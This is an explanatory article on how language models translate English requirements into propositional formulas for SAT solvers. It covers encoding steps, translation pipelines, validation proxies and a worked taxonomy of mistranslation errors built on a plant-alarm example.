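# Propositional specifications written by language models: how translation errors are detected and bounded

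## What a propositional specification is, and what a solver can and cannot guarantee

A propositional specification is a set of logical formulas that describe what a system must do. Each formula combines statements that are either true or false, using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Engineers use these formulas to check circuits, software and safety rules because a program called a solver can answer questions about them with certainty. People trained in logic have long written the formulas by hand, but large language models can now produce them directly from English requirements. The solver works only from these formulas, so if the model mistranslated a requirement, the solver's answer is still correct for the formula but may be false of the requirement.

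### The logic, through one requirement

*VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) introduces its translation system with a slightly longer version of this requirement: "If the temperature is above the threshold and cooling is offline, then shut down or sound an alarm." The requirement as quoted here contains four statements, and a translator gives each one a letter: T for "the temperature is above the threshold", C for "cooling is offline", S for "the plant shuts down", and A for "an alarm sounds". These letters are called atoms, or propositional variables, and each stands for one true-or-false statement. Connectives join them: ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then", and ↔ for "exactly when". The requirement becomes (T∧C)→(S∨A).

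A truth assignment makes each atom true or false. Four atoms allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, and the formula is false on exactly one of them: hot, cooling offline, no shutdown, no alarm. A formula built with → is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so this one is true whenever the temperature is normal. A plant that always sounds its alarm also satisfies the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) notes that logicians dispute whether this connective captures the ordinary English "if".

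The same entry defines the notions that solvers work with. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. One formula entails another if no assignment makes the first true and the second false. Two formulas are equivalent if they are true on exactly the same assignments. Entailment shows what a specification's rules require in combination. Suppose a second rule reads "if the plant shuts down, an alarm must sound", or S→A. Neither rule alone entails that an alarm must sound whenever the plant is hot and cooling is offline, but the two together do.

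### What a SAT solver does

Checking every assignment works for four atoms but soon becomes impractical, because forty atoms already allow about a trillion assignments. A SAT (satisfiability) solver searches more efficiently. It takes its input in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an "or" of atoms and negated atoms. The requirement above becomes the single clause ¬T∨¬C∨S∨A, and the second rule becomes ¬S∨A.

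To test the entailment, a user adds the claim's opposite (T, C and ¬A) and asks whether all the clauses can hold together. Since A is false, the clause ¬S∨A forces S to be false. Every part of ¬T∨¬C∨S∨A is then false, so the clauses cannot all hold. The solver answers "unsatisfiable", which means the entailment holds. On harder inputs, the solver also has to guess values, follow their consequences, and add a new clause after each contradiction so that it does not repeat the mistake. In theory, the problem is as hard as any in the class called NP. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* describes how solvers have nevertheless become everyday tools for a wide range of hard computational problems.

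The solver's answers can also be checked without trusting the solver. If it returns "satisfiable", it supplies an assignment that anyone can substitute into the formula. If it returns "unsatisfiable", it can supply a certificate, which *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes as a log of deductions that a separate program verifies step by step. Some certificate formats also list, in order, the earlier clauses that each step relies on. The checker then does no search, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that this makes it small enough for people to prove the checker correct.

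The same machinery compares two formulas. To find out whether φ and ψ are equivalent, ask whether ¬(φ↔ψ) is satisfiable, that is, whether any assignment makes one true and the other false. "Unsatisfiable" means that they are equivalent. "Satisfiable" comes with a concrete case on which they differ. Here is what the test yields when the original formula meets four rivals:

| Formula compared with (T∧C)→(S∨A) | True on how many of 16 assignments | Differs from the original on |
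|---|---|---|
| T→(C→(S∨A)) | 15 | 0, so equivalent |
| (T∧C)→(S or A, but not both) | 14 | 1 |
| (T∨C)→(S∨A) | 13 | 2 |
| (S∨A)→(T∧C) | 7 | 10 |

### What a specification layer is for

The specification layer is the set of formulas that a solver or monitor uses as the statement of what a system must do. Its oldest use is checking designs. Claude Shannon showed in 1940 that propositional formulas describe switching circuits, so the same language can express a design and its requirements. For example, a controller might sound the alarm exactly when the temperature is high and nobody has muted it, A↔(T∧¬M), and never shut the plant down. An engineer can check this design by conjoining its description with the negation of the requirement and running a solver to find a satisfying assignment. The solver finds one in which the temperature is high, cooling is offline and the alarm is muted, so the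 design violates the requirement in that state.

A second use is checking a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. The company writes its refund or leave rules as formulas, a program expresses the chatbot's answer in the same atoms, and the solver checks whether the answer contradicts the rules or follows from them. Amazon sells a checker of this kind.

Specifications can also constrain what an AI agent does. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule in English, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that enforces the rule, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. A verifier proves that the function meets those conditions, and the function then checks each action before the agent carries it out. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a benchmark of attacks against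 agents, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time on average without a defence and never with VeriGuard. Asking a model whether each action broke the rules also stopped every attack, but agents then finished 40.2% of their tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard.

The conditions in VeriGuard are richer than propositional formulas, but its main weakness also applies to propositional specifications. A language model generates the conditions, so the proof is useful only if the user has checked that the conditions match their intent, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge. At runtime, VeriGuard also relies on another model call to extract the facts of each proposed action from text. A propositional monitor that gets the truth values of its atoms this way can give the wrong result even when its formula is correct.

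### The step that no solver checks

In VeriTrans, a language model translates the text into a formula, and ordinary deterministic programs convert the formula to CNF and solve it. Rewriting a formula into CNF by algebra alone can make it exponentially longer, so Liu and Srivastva's program uses the Tseitin encoding. The encoding introduces a new atom for each part of the formula (say X for T∧C) and adds clauses that force the atom to have the same truth value as that part. The result is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so the solver's yes-or-no answer holds for both, although the extra atoms mean that the two formulas are not strictly equivalent.

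The first step, translation into a formula, is the only one that can't be checked mechanically. VeriTrans runs its model at temperature zero to make the output repeatable, but the model can still repeat a mistranslation. Suppose it reverses the implication and writes (S∨A)→(T∧C). A plant that overheats with its cooling offline and does nothing satisfies this formula, so the solver will certify it and, if asked, supply a valid proof.

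*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent example for programs. If a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Its benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of English descriptions and contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 contracts still pass verification. Dafny contracts use a richer logic than propositional formulas, but the result applies equally to SAT solvers, because they too receive only the formula, not the English description.

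This division of labour between model and solver took shape in 2023. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had a language model translate reasoning problems into one of four formal languages and passed the result to a matching solver. It reported an average gain of 39.2% over prompting the model directly, and called the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues) left both planning and execution to the solver Z3, and guaranteed the answer only with respect to the specification that the model had parsed. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) translated problems into first-order logic, ran a theorem prover on ten sampled translations and took a majority vote. On one expert-written test set, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% when it reasoned in English, a difference that was not significant. Some failures were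 small omissions. Given that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*, the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person.

### What counts as a faithful translation

A translation is faithful if its formula is logically equivalent to an admissible reading of the text, meaning one that a competent person could reasonably give it. A text may have several admissible readings. "Shut down or sound an alarm" most naturally permits doing both, but someone could read it as a choice between the two, which is what the formula with "but not both" expresses. The formulas for these two readings differ only on the assignment where all four atoms are true. The reversed implication matches no admissible reading.

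*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) builds this latitude into its definition of autoformalization, the usual name for automatic translation from ordinary language into logic. A system may return different formulas for the same sentence on different runs, and these need not be equivalent, provided that each one matches the sentence. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, are stricter. They work in first-order logic and count a formula as correct only if it permits exactly the cases the user intends, so a formula for ambiguous text must match the reading the user has in mind. The looser standard seems fairer to a translator that has only the text, but a formula can meet it and still not be what the user wanted.

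The stricter definition does split errors in a useful way. Dai and colleagues call a formula sound if every case it permits is intended, and complete if it permits every intended case. On the natural reading, (T∨C)→(S∨A) is sound but incomplete: it demands a response whenever either condition holds, and so forbids two situations that the requirement allows. (Readers of this literature should watch the vocabulary. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round.)

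All of this assumes agreement on what the atoms mean, because nothing inside a formula ties T to temperature. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) shows that renaming the symbols of a first-order formula leaves it logically identical while removing every hint of its subject. It concludes that comparing formalizations is not a well-defined problem until someone fixes the intended meanings. The same applies to propositional atoms. If one translator uses T and C while another uses a single atom for "hot with cooling offline", a solver cannot usefully compare their formulas until someone states how the two vocabularies correspond.

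### Why every validator relies on a substitute

The equivalence test compares two formulas, so someone must translate the English sentence into a formula before the test can use it. Whether that translation is faithful is the original question again. A reference formula from a human expert has the same problem, because testing against it shows only whether the model's formula is equivalent to the expert's. If the text has two admissible readings and the model's formula faithfully translates the one the expert didn't choose, it will fail the test.

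Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs and point out that no procedure can directly test whether a given program belongs to it. Some restricted forms of English do have exact grammars and meanings, and the paper takes roughly this route, with a formal query language close enough to English for the user to read and confirm. This approach depends on the user's confirmation, because it makes the gap between what the user meant and what the query means easier to inspect but does not remove it.

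So a validator, meaning any procedure that judges whether to trust a formula as a translation, has to measure something else that tends to accompany faithfulness. It may test the formula on example cases, translate it back into English, compare it with a second translation, or check whether the solver's final answer is right. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes the aim as a mechanizable definition of equivalence that is as close as possible to the intuitive one. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) calls such checks proxies and distinguishes a prover's acceptance of a formula from the preservation of meaning, since a program can directly establish only the first. These proxies vary a lot in quality. All the formulas in the table above are satisfiable, so a validator that checked only for satisfiability would pass them all, including the reversed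 implication.

Human judgment is the nearest thing to a final authority, and Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle, but people still miss errors. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs but didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list satisfied it. The fix replaced an "if … then" with an "exactly when". The same mistake is just as easy to make in propositional logic.

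### What propositional logic leaves out

Propositional logic does not represent the structure inside an atom. It cannot derive "Socrates is mortal" from "All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man", because the inference depends on the word "all". First-order logic adds quantifiers for "all" and "some". Temporal logic adds "always", "until" and "eventually", so it can express requirements such as "the alarm must sound until an operator resets it". Propositional logic also lacks arithmetic. If one atom means "above 80 degrees" and another means "above 90", an assignment can make only the second true unless someone adds the rule that the second implies the first. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Z3, handle numbers directly. When the cases are finite, a propositional formula can often replace a richer one. For a plant with three pumps, "every pump is running" becomes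 P₁∧P₂∧P₃.

Much of the evidence on machine translation into logic comes from richer languages, such as first-order and temporal logic. It applies to propositional formulas to the extent that the difficulty lies in working out what the English means, including whether "or" is inclusive, which part of an "if" sentence is the condition, how much a "not" negates, and whether the text leaves something unstated. Mistakes about the order of quantifiers or the timing of events have no direct propositional counterpart, so error rates from first-order or temporal benchmarks can't be used as estimates for propositional translation. Formal checks are stronger for propositional logic. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of first-order formulas, but a solver can in principle always decide it for propositional formulas, though hard instances may take impractically long.

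## Translating a requirement into a formula, step by step

Most systems that translate requirements into logic follow the same sequence. They split the text, choose which atoms the formulas may use, have a language model write the formulas, parse its output, join the formulas into one specification, and convert that into clauses for a solver. Everything from the parsing onwards is ordinary programming. Choices made in the earlier steps affect how often the formula is wrong.

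### Splitting the text

Short pieces seem to be easier to translate. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) trained several models to turn English sentences into first-order logic and found a correlation of −0.318 between a sentence's length and an exact match with the reference formula. Splitting also keeps a model from merging or skipping sentences. For this reason, Lang2Logic, the system Pan, Kodakandla and Farooque (2025) describe in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Logical Translation*, sends sentences to OpenAI's o1-mini one at a time.

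Translating each sentence separately loses context. Suppose the plant's requirement continues with "This does not apply during repairs." A model given only this sentence lacks the information to resolve "this", and a model given only the previous sentence will write (T∧C)→(S∨A). The correct formula has an extra atom R, for "the plant is under repair", in its condition: (T∧C∧¬R)→(S∨A). Joining a second formula to the first with "and" can't produce this, because an added formula can only forbid more cases, while an exception has to permit some that the first formula forbids.

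Translating the whole document at once avoids the problem when the document is small. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine in one batch, using a logic with arithmetic, and the solver Z3 could read the result on the first attempt. Hall and Eiers note that industrial documents are often ten times as long.

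### Choosing the atoms

Each atom needs a written definition that specifies when it is true. "Cooling is offline," for example, does not make clear whether a pump running at half power counts as offline, so two people can read the same formula and disagree about what it requires.

A model can invent the atoms while it writes the formula, or someone can supply them beforehand. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested the first option. They had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each translate 15 real requirements five times, then checked all 450 formulas by hand. The errors included 29 badly formed atoms, 8 atoms with negative wording and 12 cases of defined but unused atoms. The formulas were in temporal logic, but atoms work the same way in propositional logic, so the same faults can occur there.

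The most common fault was packing several conditions into one atom. In the running example, a model might define H as "the temperature is high and cooling is offline" and write H→(S∨A). This translates the one requirement correctly but leaves no atom for a later rule about temperature alone. Models also tended to create a separate atom for the negation of an existing one. If one rule uses C for "cooling is offline" and another uses N for "cooling is online", a solver will allow cases in which both are true unless someone adds N↔¬C.

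Negatively worded atoms are easy to negate twice by mistake. A worked example in the Lang2Logic paper defines P as "The circus does not have a carousel" and then uses ¬P in a formula. Read literally, ¬P means that the circus has a carousel, presumably the opposite of the intended meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend atoms that are positive, express a single condition, and can be reused in many rules. They suggest that supplying such atoms in advance may improve accuracy, but they did not test this.

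Vossel and colleagues measured how much supplying predicate names helps a model translate into first-order logic, where predicates such as Student(x) play roughly the role of atoms. Their best model, Flan-T5-XXL, produced a formula equivalent to the reference 39% of the time when it had to find its own names, and 70% of the time when it was given the names used in the reference. Some of that gap came only from spelling, because the score without supplied names rose to 55% when a program first matched similarly spelled names. The remaining 15 points are probably closer to the real benefit of supplying names, although some synonyms must still have counted as errors.

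In the same experiments, adding irrelevant names to the list barely lowered the score, to 69%, so a project can supply one long vocabulary for all its requirements. But when the model had to predict the list before translating with it, the score fell to 28%, well below the score with no list, which suggests that a wrong vocabulary is worse than none.

Hall and Eiers include a fixed list of 85 variables, each with a type and a description, in every prompt so that formulas from separate calls are compatible. They leave building such a list automatically to future work. If a supplied list has no atom for the alarm, the model must either omit the alarm or use another atom for it. A good prompt should let the model report the missing atom instead.

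### Asking for the formula, directly or through structured English

The simplest prompt contains the text, the atoms with their definitions, and a request for a single formula. Liu and Srivastva's VeriTrans prompt also requires explicit negation signs and full parentheses. The parentheses matter because different programs may group an unparenthesized formula in different ways. By the usual convention, T∧C→S∨A means (T∧C)→(S∨A), but a parser that binds → more tightly than ∧ and more loosely than ∨ would read it as T∧(C→(S∨A)). That formula would require the temperature to be above the threshold at all times. Lang2Logic avoids the issue by having its model write function calls, such as Implies(And(T,C),Or(S,A)).

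In another approach, the model rewrites the requirement in restricted English, and a program converts the result into logic by fixed rules. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, which does this for temporal logic. One of its restricted languages, FRETish, has slots for when a rule applies, what triggers it, how soon the system must respond, and what the response is. The running example would become something like "whenever temperature is high and cooling is offline, immediately shut down or sound an alarm." The model splits the original sentence into parts and proposes several entries for each slot, which produces many candidate formulas at once.

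Mendoza and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with systems that translate directly into temporal logic, using 218 requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other equipment. Each system produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best competitor with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times as accurate with GPT-4.1. It also did better overall than a competitor that received the same patterns as ARTEMIS but written as formulas instead of English, which suggests that the English itself helps. ARTEMIS found no plausible formula for 14% of the requirements, even among up to 1,000 candidates.

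A restricted English like FRETish would probably help a propositional translator less, because many of the choices in FRETish concern timing, such as whether a rule applies the first time a condition becomes true or every time, and propositional formulas do not express timing. The restricted English would still give someone who doesn't read logic something to check.

ARTEMIS relies on such a person twice. The user first confirms that the parts of the sentence neither omit nor add anything. The system then shows short examples of behaviour and asks whether the requirement allows each one, choosing examples so that either answer eliminates about half of the candidates. In a simulation that took its answers from an expert's formula, no requirement needed more than 11 examples, compared with up to 93 for an earlier tool.

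In propositional logic, each example is a single truth assignment. The case "hot, cooling offline, shutdown and alarm together" separates the inclusive reading of "or" from the exclusive one. A question can't always halve the remaining candidates. Suppose they are the original formula and three of its rivals from earlier (the exclusive "or", the version with T∨C, and the reversed implication). Each of the 16 assignments either separates one formula from the other three or separates none, so a user could need three questions to reach the right one.

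### Free output or a forced grammar

A parser can read a formula only if it is well formed. One way to ensure this is to let the model write freely, parse the result, and send any error message back for another try. Hall and Eiers allow up to five retries. This method guarantees only that the last version parses, and the model could remove an error by dropping the part of the formula that caused it.

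The alternative is grammar-constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder sets the probability of each token that the grammar forbids to zero and rescales the others. If p(w) is the model's probability for token w, and G is the set of tokens that could still lead to a valid formula, the new probability is

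p′(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v), summing over all v in G,

for each w in G. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses this method to guarantee grammatical formulas. For smaller models it may also save prompt space: Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, found that grammar constraints can take the place of worked examples.

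Rescaling the probabilities can lead to a wrong formula. Suppose the model has written ((T∧C) and gives 95% probability to the word "requires" (which the grammar forbids), 3% to ∧ and 2% to →. After rescaling, ∧ has 60% and → has 40%. A decoder that always picks the most likely token writes ∧, and the finished formula is ((T∧C)∧(S∨A)). This formula parses, but it holds only if the plant is always hot with its cooling offline.

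*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of trap in tasks unrelated to logic, such as labelling names in text, and reports that it is worst when the prompt is vague or the model follows instructions poorly. Training small models to suit the grammar raised their scores by 9.8 points on average over plain masking. According to *CRANE* (2025), strict grammars also limit what a model can work out, because they leave it no room to write out intermediate reasoning. The paper proposes a larger grammar that allows reasoning steps.

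Guaranteeing valid syntax may not help strong models much. Newcomb and Ochoa let their models write freely and recorded only 2 syntax errors, not counting harmless swaps such as → for ->. They also recorded 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement, none of which a grammar would have caught.

### From formula to clauses

The parser turns the text of the formula into a tree. In the running example, → is at the top of the tree, with T∧C on one side and S∨A on the other. Solvers take numbered variables as input, so a program then replaces the names with numbers, for instance 1 for T, 2 for C, 3 for S and 4 for A. Every formula in the specification must use the same numbering, or the solver will treat unrelated statements as the same one.

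Next, the program joins all the formulas with "and", along with any background rules such as N↔¬C. Shared atoms let the rules work together. The plant's second rule, S→A, combines with the first to entail that an alarm must sound whenever the plant is hot and cooling is offline. If the model had used a new atom B, for "the alarm is active", in the second rule, the rules would no longer entail this, because the solver could satisfy both with T, C, S and B true and A false.

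The last step converts the specification into clauses. The first rule can be converted using algebra alone. An implication φ→ψ is equivalent to ¬φ∨ψ, so the rule becomes ¬(T∧C)∨(S∨A). Moving the negation inward turns ¬(T∧C) into ¬T∨¬C, which gives the single clause ¬T∨¬C∨S∨A.

Other formulas grow badly under this treatment. Multiplying out (a₁∧b₁)∨(a₂∧b₂)∨…∨(aₙ∧bₙ) means picking one atom from each pair in every possible way, which gives 2ⁿ clauses. Twenty pairs produce more than a million. The Tseitin encoding avoids this by giving each part of the formula a name of its own. For the running example, it introduces three auxiliary atoms:

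| New atom | Must have the same truth value as | Clauses that force this |
|---|---|---|
| X | T∧C | ¬X∨T, ¬X∨C, X∨¬T∨¬C |
| Y | S∨A | ¬Y∨S∨A, Y∨¬S, Y∨¬A |
| Z | X→Y | ¬Z∨¬X∨Y, Z∨X, Z∨¬Y |

A final clause, consisting of Z alone, requires the whole formula to be true. The encoding replaces one clause with ten here, which is wasteful for such a small formula. But each ∧, ∨ or → adds only three clauses and each ↔ adds four, so the twenty pairs above need only 118 clauses.

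The ten clauses are satisfiable exactly when the original formula is. If an assignment to T, C, S and A makes the original formula true, then giving X, Y and Z the values of the parts they name satisfies all ten clauses. Conversely, if an assignment satisfies all ten clauses, the first nine force Z to have the same truth value as the original formula, and the tenth makes Z true, so the original formula is true.

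The original formula and its encoding are still not equivalent over all seven atoms. When T, C and A are true and S is false, the original formula is true whatever value X has, but the encoding is false if X is false, because the clause X∨¬T∨¬C fails. Of the 128 assignments to the seven atoms, the original formula is true on 120 (15 for its own four atoms, times 8 for the other three) and the encoding on only 15.

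If two people encode the same formula with different auxiliary atoms, their clauses will fail a direct equivalence test. A test that compares two formulas φ and ψ therefore has to build ¬(φ↔ψ) from the original formulas first and then encode it.

### VeriTrans as a complete pipeline

VeriTrans, from April 2026, combines these steps for propositional logic. It prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write one formula from the English conditions and a list of permitted symbols. Deterministic code then parses the formula, applies the Tseitin encoding and runs the solver MiniSat. The system also scores each formula by translating it back into English, and accepts formulas based on the score. It logs every prompt, output and running time, so an engineer who finds a wrong result can trace it to a particular call.

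Liu and Srivastva also tested fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. Before fine-tuning, the model's formulas led the solver to the right answer, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", on 91.8% of 201 specifications from SATBench, a set of logic puzzles. Training on 100 examples raised this to 94.5%, a gain of about five specifications, and training on 300 did not improve it further. The gain may not transfer to other kinds of text, since the training examples came from the same benchmark. The benchmark also supplies the symbols for each puzzle, so the model did not have to choose the atoms.

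The paper gives inconsistent figures for the similarity between the original text and the back-translation. The gain from fine-tuning is about 1 to 1.5 percentage points in the summary and statistical tests, but 7 points in the table of results for the 201 specifications, where the mean rises from 80.2% to 87.2% with 100 examples. Liu and Srivastva do not explain the difference, so neither figure is safe to rely on.

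At temperature zero, VeriTrans's model chooses the most probable token at every step, so it tends to repeat its mistakes along with its correct formulas. In Newcomb and Ochoa's results, repeatability and correctness were only loosely connected. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate of their six models, with 83% of its formulas correct, but the least consistent: two of its attempts at the same requirement had the same structure only 37% of the time. Often its formulas looked different but meant the same thing. Some models also failed consistently. On a requirement that permitted a manual override except under two named conditions, four of the six models produced no correct formula in five attempts each. Many of the formulas for this requirement said only that the override must be available outside those conditions and did not forbid it within them.

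### A hand-written grammar as a second parser

Lang2Logic (December 2025), which shares two authors with VeriTrans, adds an independent check on the model. After o1-mini translates a sentence, a second program parses the same sentence with a large hand-written English grammar and builds a formula by fixed rules. If the two formulas differ, the system treats the model's as a hallucination and the other as the correction, then fine-tunes the model on the pair.

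The paper's example is a clumsy sentence saying that peanuts grow on the ground, and that when people move them to a forest they will not live "and implies that" the forest is a bad place for them. The model treated "implies" as a logical connective and wrote (Q∧(R→S))→T, where T is evidently a new atom for the forest being a bad place. The grammar produced a formula equivalent to Q∧(R→(S∧T)). Unlike the grammar's formula, the model's does not assert that peanuts grow on the ground. But the English is odd enough that a reader could reasonably be unsure what "implies" means there, and the method assumes that the grammar is always right. If the grammar cannot parse a sentence, the method has no formula to compare with the model's.

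Pan and colleagues report very little evaluation. Their paper gives two worked examples and states a "100%" improvement on inputs with the same type of hallucination, but not how many inputs they tried. *LangSAT* (2025) nevertheless uses Lang2Logic as the front end of a SAT-solving system and calls its translations reliable.

Lang2Logic also simplifies the final clauses, which makes mistakes harder to trace. In its other example, four sentences about a circus reduce to four facts: it has a rollercoaster and a carousel but no ferris wheel or trapeze. These facts follow from the formulas, but the "if and only if" sentence no longer has its own clause for a reviewer to compare it with. Keeping the unsimplified formulas next to their source sentences would solve this.

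### Formalizing a long document

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how Amazon's Policy Model Creator turns company policies into formulas for an SMT solver. To handle documents that are too long to translate in one piece, it cuts the text into spans. For each span, a language model picks out the statements it can formalize, declares variables with English descriptions, and writes rules. The model's input includes the variables it has already declared for that span, which discourages duplicates. If a declaration or rule is malformed, the program returns it to the model with the reason for the failure, so that repairs stay within the span.

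Each span now has its own vocabulary, and the program has to merge them. It computes an embedding for each variable, a list of numbers representing the meaning of its text, and merges variables whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Variables that share a name but aren't merged get new names. The program then rewrites the rules with the merged variables and removes exact duplicates. On a 274-page document, this produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. An and colleagues report that the size of the model grew smoothly with the number of pages, but they give no accuracy figure for this run.

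Merging can introduce errors that were not in any single translation. Texts with opposite meanings may have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words. Suppose one span of the plant's manual yields C, "cooling is offline", and another yields N, "cooling is online", with the rule N→¬A: no alarm while cooling is online. If the program merges N into C, that rule becomes C→¬A. The other two rules require an alarm whenever the plant is hot with cooling offline, so the merged specification entails ¬(T∧C), which means this dangerous state can never occur. The specification is still satisfiable, so a simple consistency check would not detect the error.

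Merging too little is also a problem, because when two variables stand for the same condition, rules that use one don't interact with rules that use the other. This happened with the second alarm atom. An and colleagues found that variables with overlapping meanings also made it hard to translate a chatbot's answers consistently, because different translations could pick different variables.

Merging also doesn't restore context that splitting removed. An early section of an airline's refund policy denies refunds to passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, and a later section lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The program turned both into unconditional rules. A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated would then have to be both eligible and ineligible, so the rules exclude the case that the exception describes. An and colleagues found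 this pattern repeatedly, and revising this one policy model by hand took several person-hours.

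## The ways a translation goes wrong

A mistranslated formula forbids cases that its source text permits, permits cases that the text forbids, or does both. Sorting errors this way shows what harm they can do, because a solver works only with the cases that a formula permits. It does not show what caused the errors.

### Too strong, too weak, or neither

A formula is too strong if its only errors are forbidding cases that the text allows, and too weak if its only errors are permitting cases that the text forbids. A formula with both kinds of error is neither stronger nor weaker than the text.

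The running example, (T∧C)→(S∨A), permits 15 of the 16 cases. It forbids only the dangerous one, in which the plant is hot (T) with its cooling offline (C) but neither shuts down (S) nor sounds an alarm (A). Six mistakes change it as follows:

| Mistake | Resulting formula | Cases permitted | Wrongly forbidden | Wrongly permitted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" read as "or" in the condition | (T∨C)→(S∨A) | 13 | 2 | 0 | too strong |
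| Condition dropped | S∨A | 12 | 3 | 0 | too strong |
| Invented rule against shutdown and alarm together | ((T∧C)→(S∨A))∧¬(S∧A) | 11 | 4 | 0 | too strong |
| Whole requirement dropped | none | 16 | 0 | 1 | too weak |
| Misplaced negation | (T∧¬C)→(S∨A) | 15 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Reversed implication | (S∨A)→(T∧C) | 7 | 9 | 1 | neither |

A wrong translation can permit as many cases as the original. The formula with the misplaced negation permits 15, as the original does, but one of them is the dangerous case. The share of cases on which two formulas agree is also a poor guide. Dropping the requirement changes one case in 16, for 94% agreement, while reading "and" as "or" changes two, for 88%. Most engineers would still prefer the "or" mistake, because it makes the plant respond too often, whereas dropping the requirement leaves it with no rule.

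The original formula forbids only one case, so any weaker formula over the same four atoms permits every case. A subtler weakening needs another atom. Suppose the model adds an exception for repairs (R) that isn't in the original and writes (T∧C∧¬R)→(S∨A). Over five atoms, the original permits 30 of 32 cases and this formula permits 31. The extra case is the dangerous one that the original forbids, occurring during a repair.

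An omission can make a specification weaker or stronger. Leaving out a whole rule makes it weaker, but leaving out a condition makes it stronger, because the rule then applies in more situations. Leaving out one of the permitted responses also makes it stronger, so (T∧C)→S no longer allows an alarm on its own. A reviewer who notices an omission still has to work out whether it made the formula weaker or stronger.

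Whether it is worse for a formula to be too weak or too strong depends on how the specification is used. If engineers check a design against it, a formula that is too weak can let a dangerous design pass. One that is too strong rejects good designs, but someone will probably notice the error from the solver's counterexample. The risk is different when the formulas serve as premises, as when a program uses a refund policy to derive who is eligible. Each extra premise then makes more conclusions provable. At the extreme, contradictory premises permit no cases and entail every statement.

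### Altered, invented and missing content

The reversed implication and the misplaced negation are examples of semantic drift, in which the formula keeps the subject matter of the text but changes its meaning. The rule against shutting down and sounding an alarm together is a hallucinated constraint, because the text neither states nor implies it. The invented repair exception is also a hallucination, although it removes a requirement instead of adding one.

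*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts errors in first-order logic into mistranslations, fabrications, omissions and contradictions. Most of its categories also apply to propositional formulas, except those that concern quantifiers and the order of a predicate's arguments. The scheme describes what happened to the content, so it has to be combined with a description of how each error changes the cases the formula permits. For example, it classifies both a missing premise and a missing "if" part as omissions, though the first permits more cases and the second permits fewer.

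Underspecification is harder to classify because the gap may already be in the text. The plant's requirement doesn't specify whether the plant may shut down when it is cool, and a faithful formula leaves that open too. The author may have meant shutdowns and alarms to happen only in the emergency. If a model guesses this and writes (T∧C)↔(S∨A), the formula permits only 6 cases. Even if that guess is right, the formula adds a constraint that the text doesn't contain and nobody has confirmed. A formula can also leave open something that the text specifies, in which case it is too weak.

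Wrong atoms change the permitted cases too. The plant's two rules, (T∧C)→(S∨A) and S→A, together permit 11 of 16 cases. If the second rule uses a separate alarm atom B, the solver accepts another 11 cases, in which A and B disagree. Splitting an atom can only weaken a specification, because it drops the rule A↔B. Merging two atoms has the opposite effect, because it amounts to adding a rule that they always have the same truth value. If a program merged S and A, the first rule's 15 cases would shrink to 7, and the specification could no longer describe an alarm without a shutdown.

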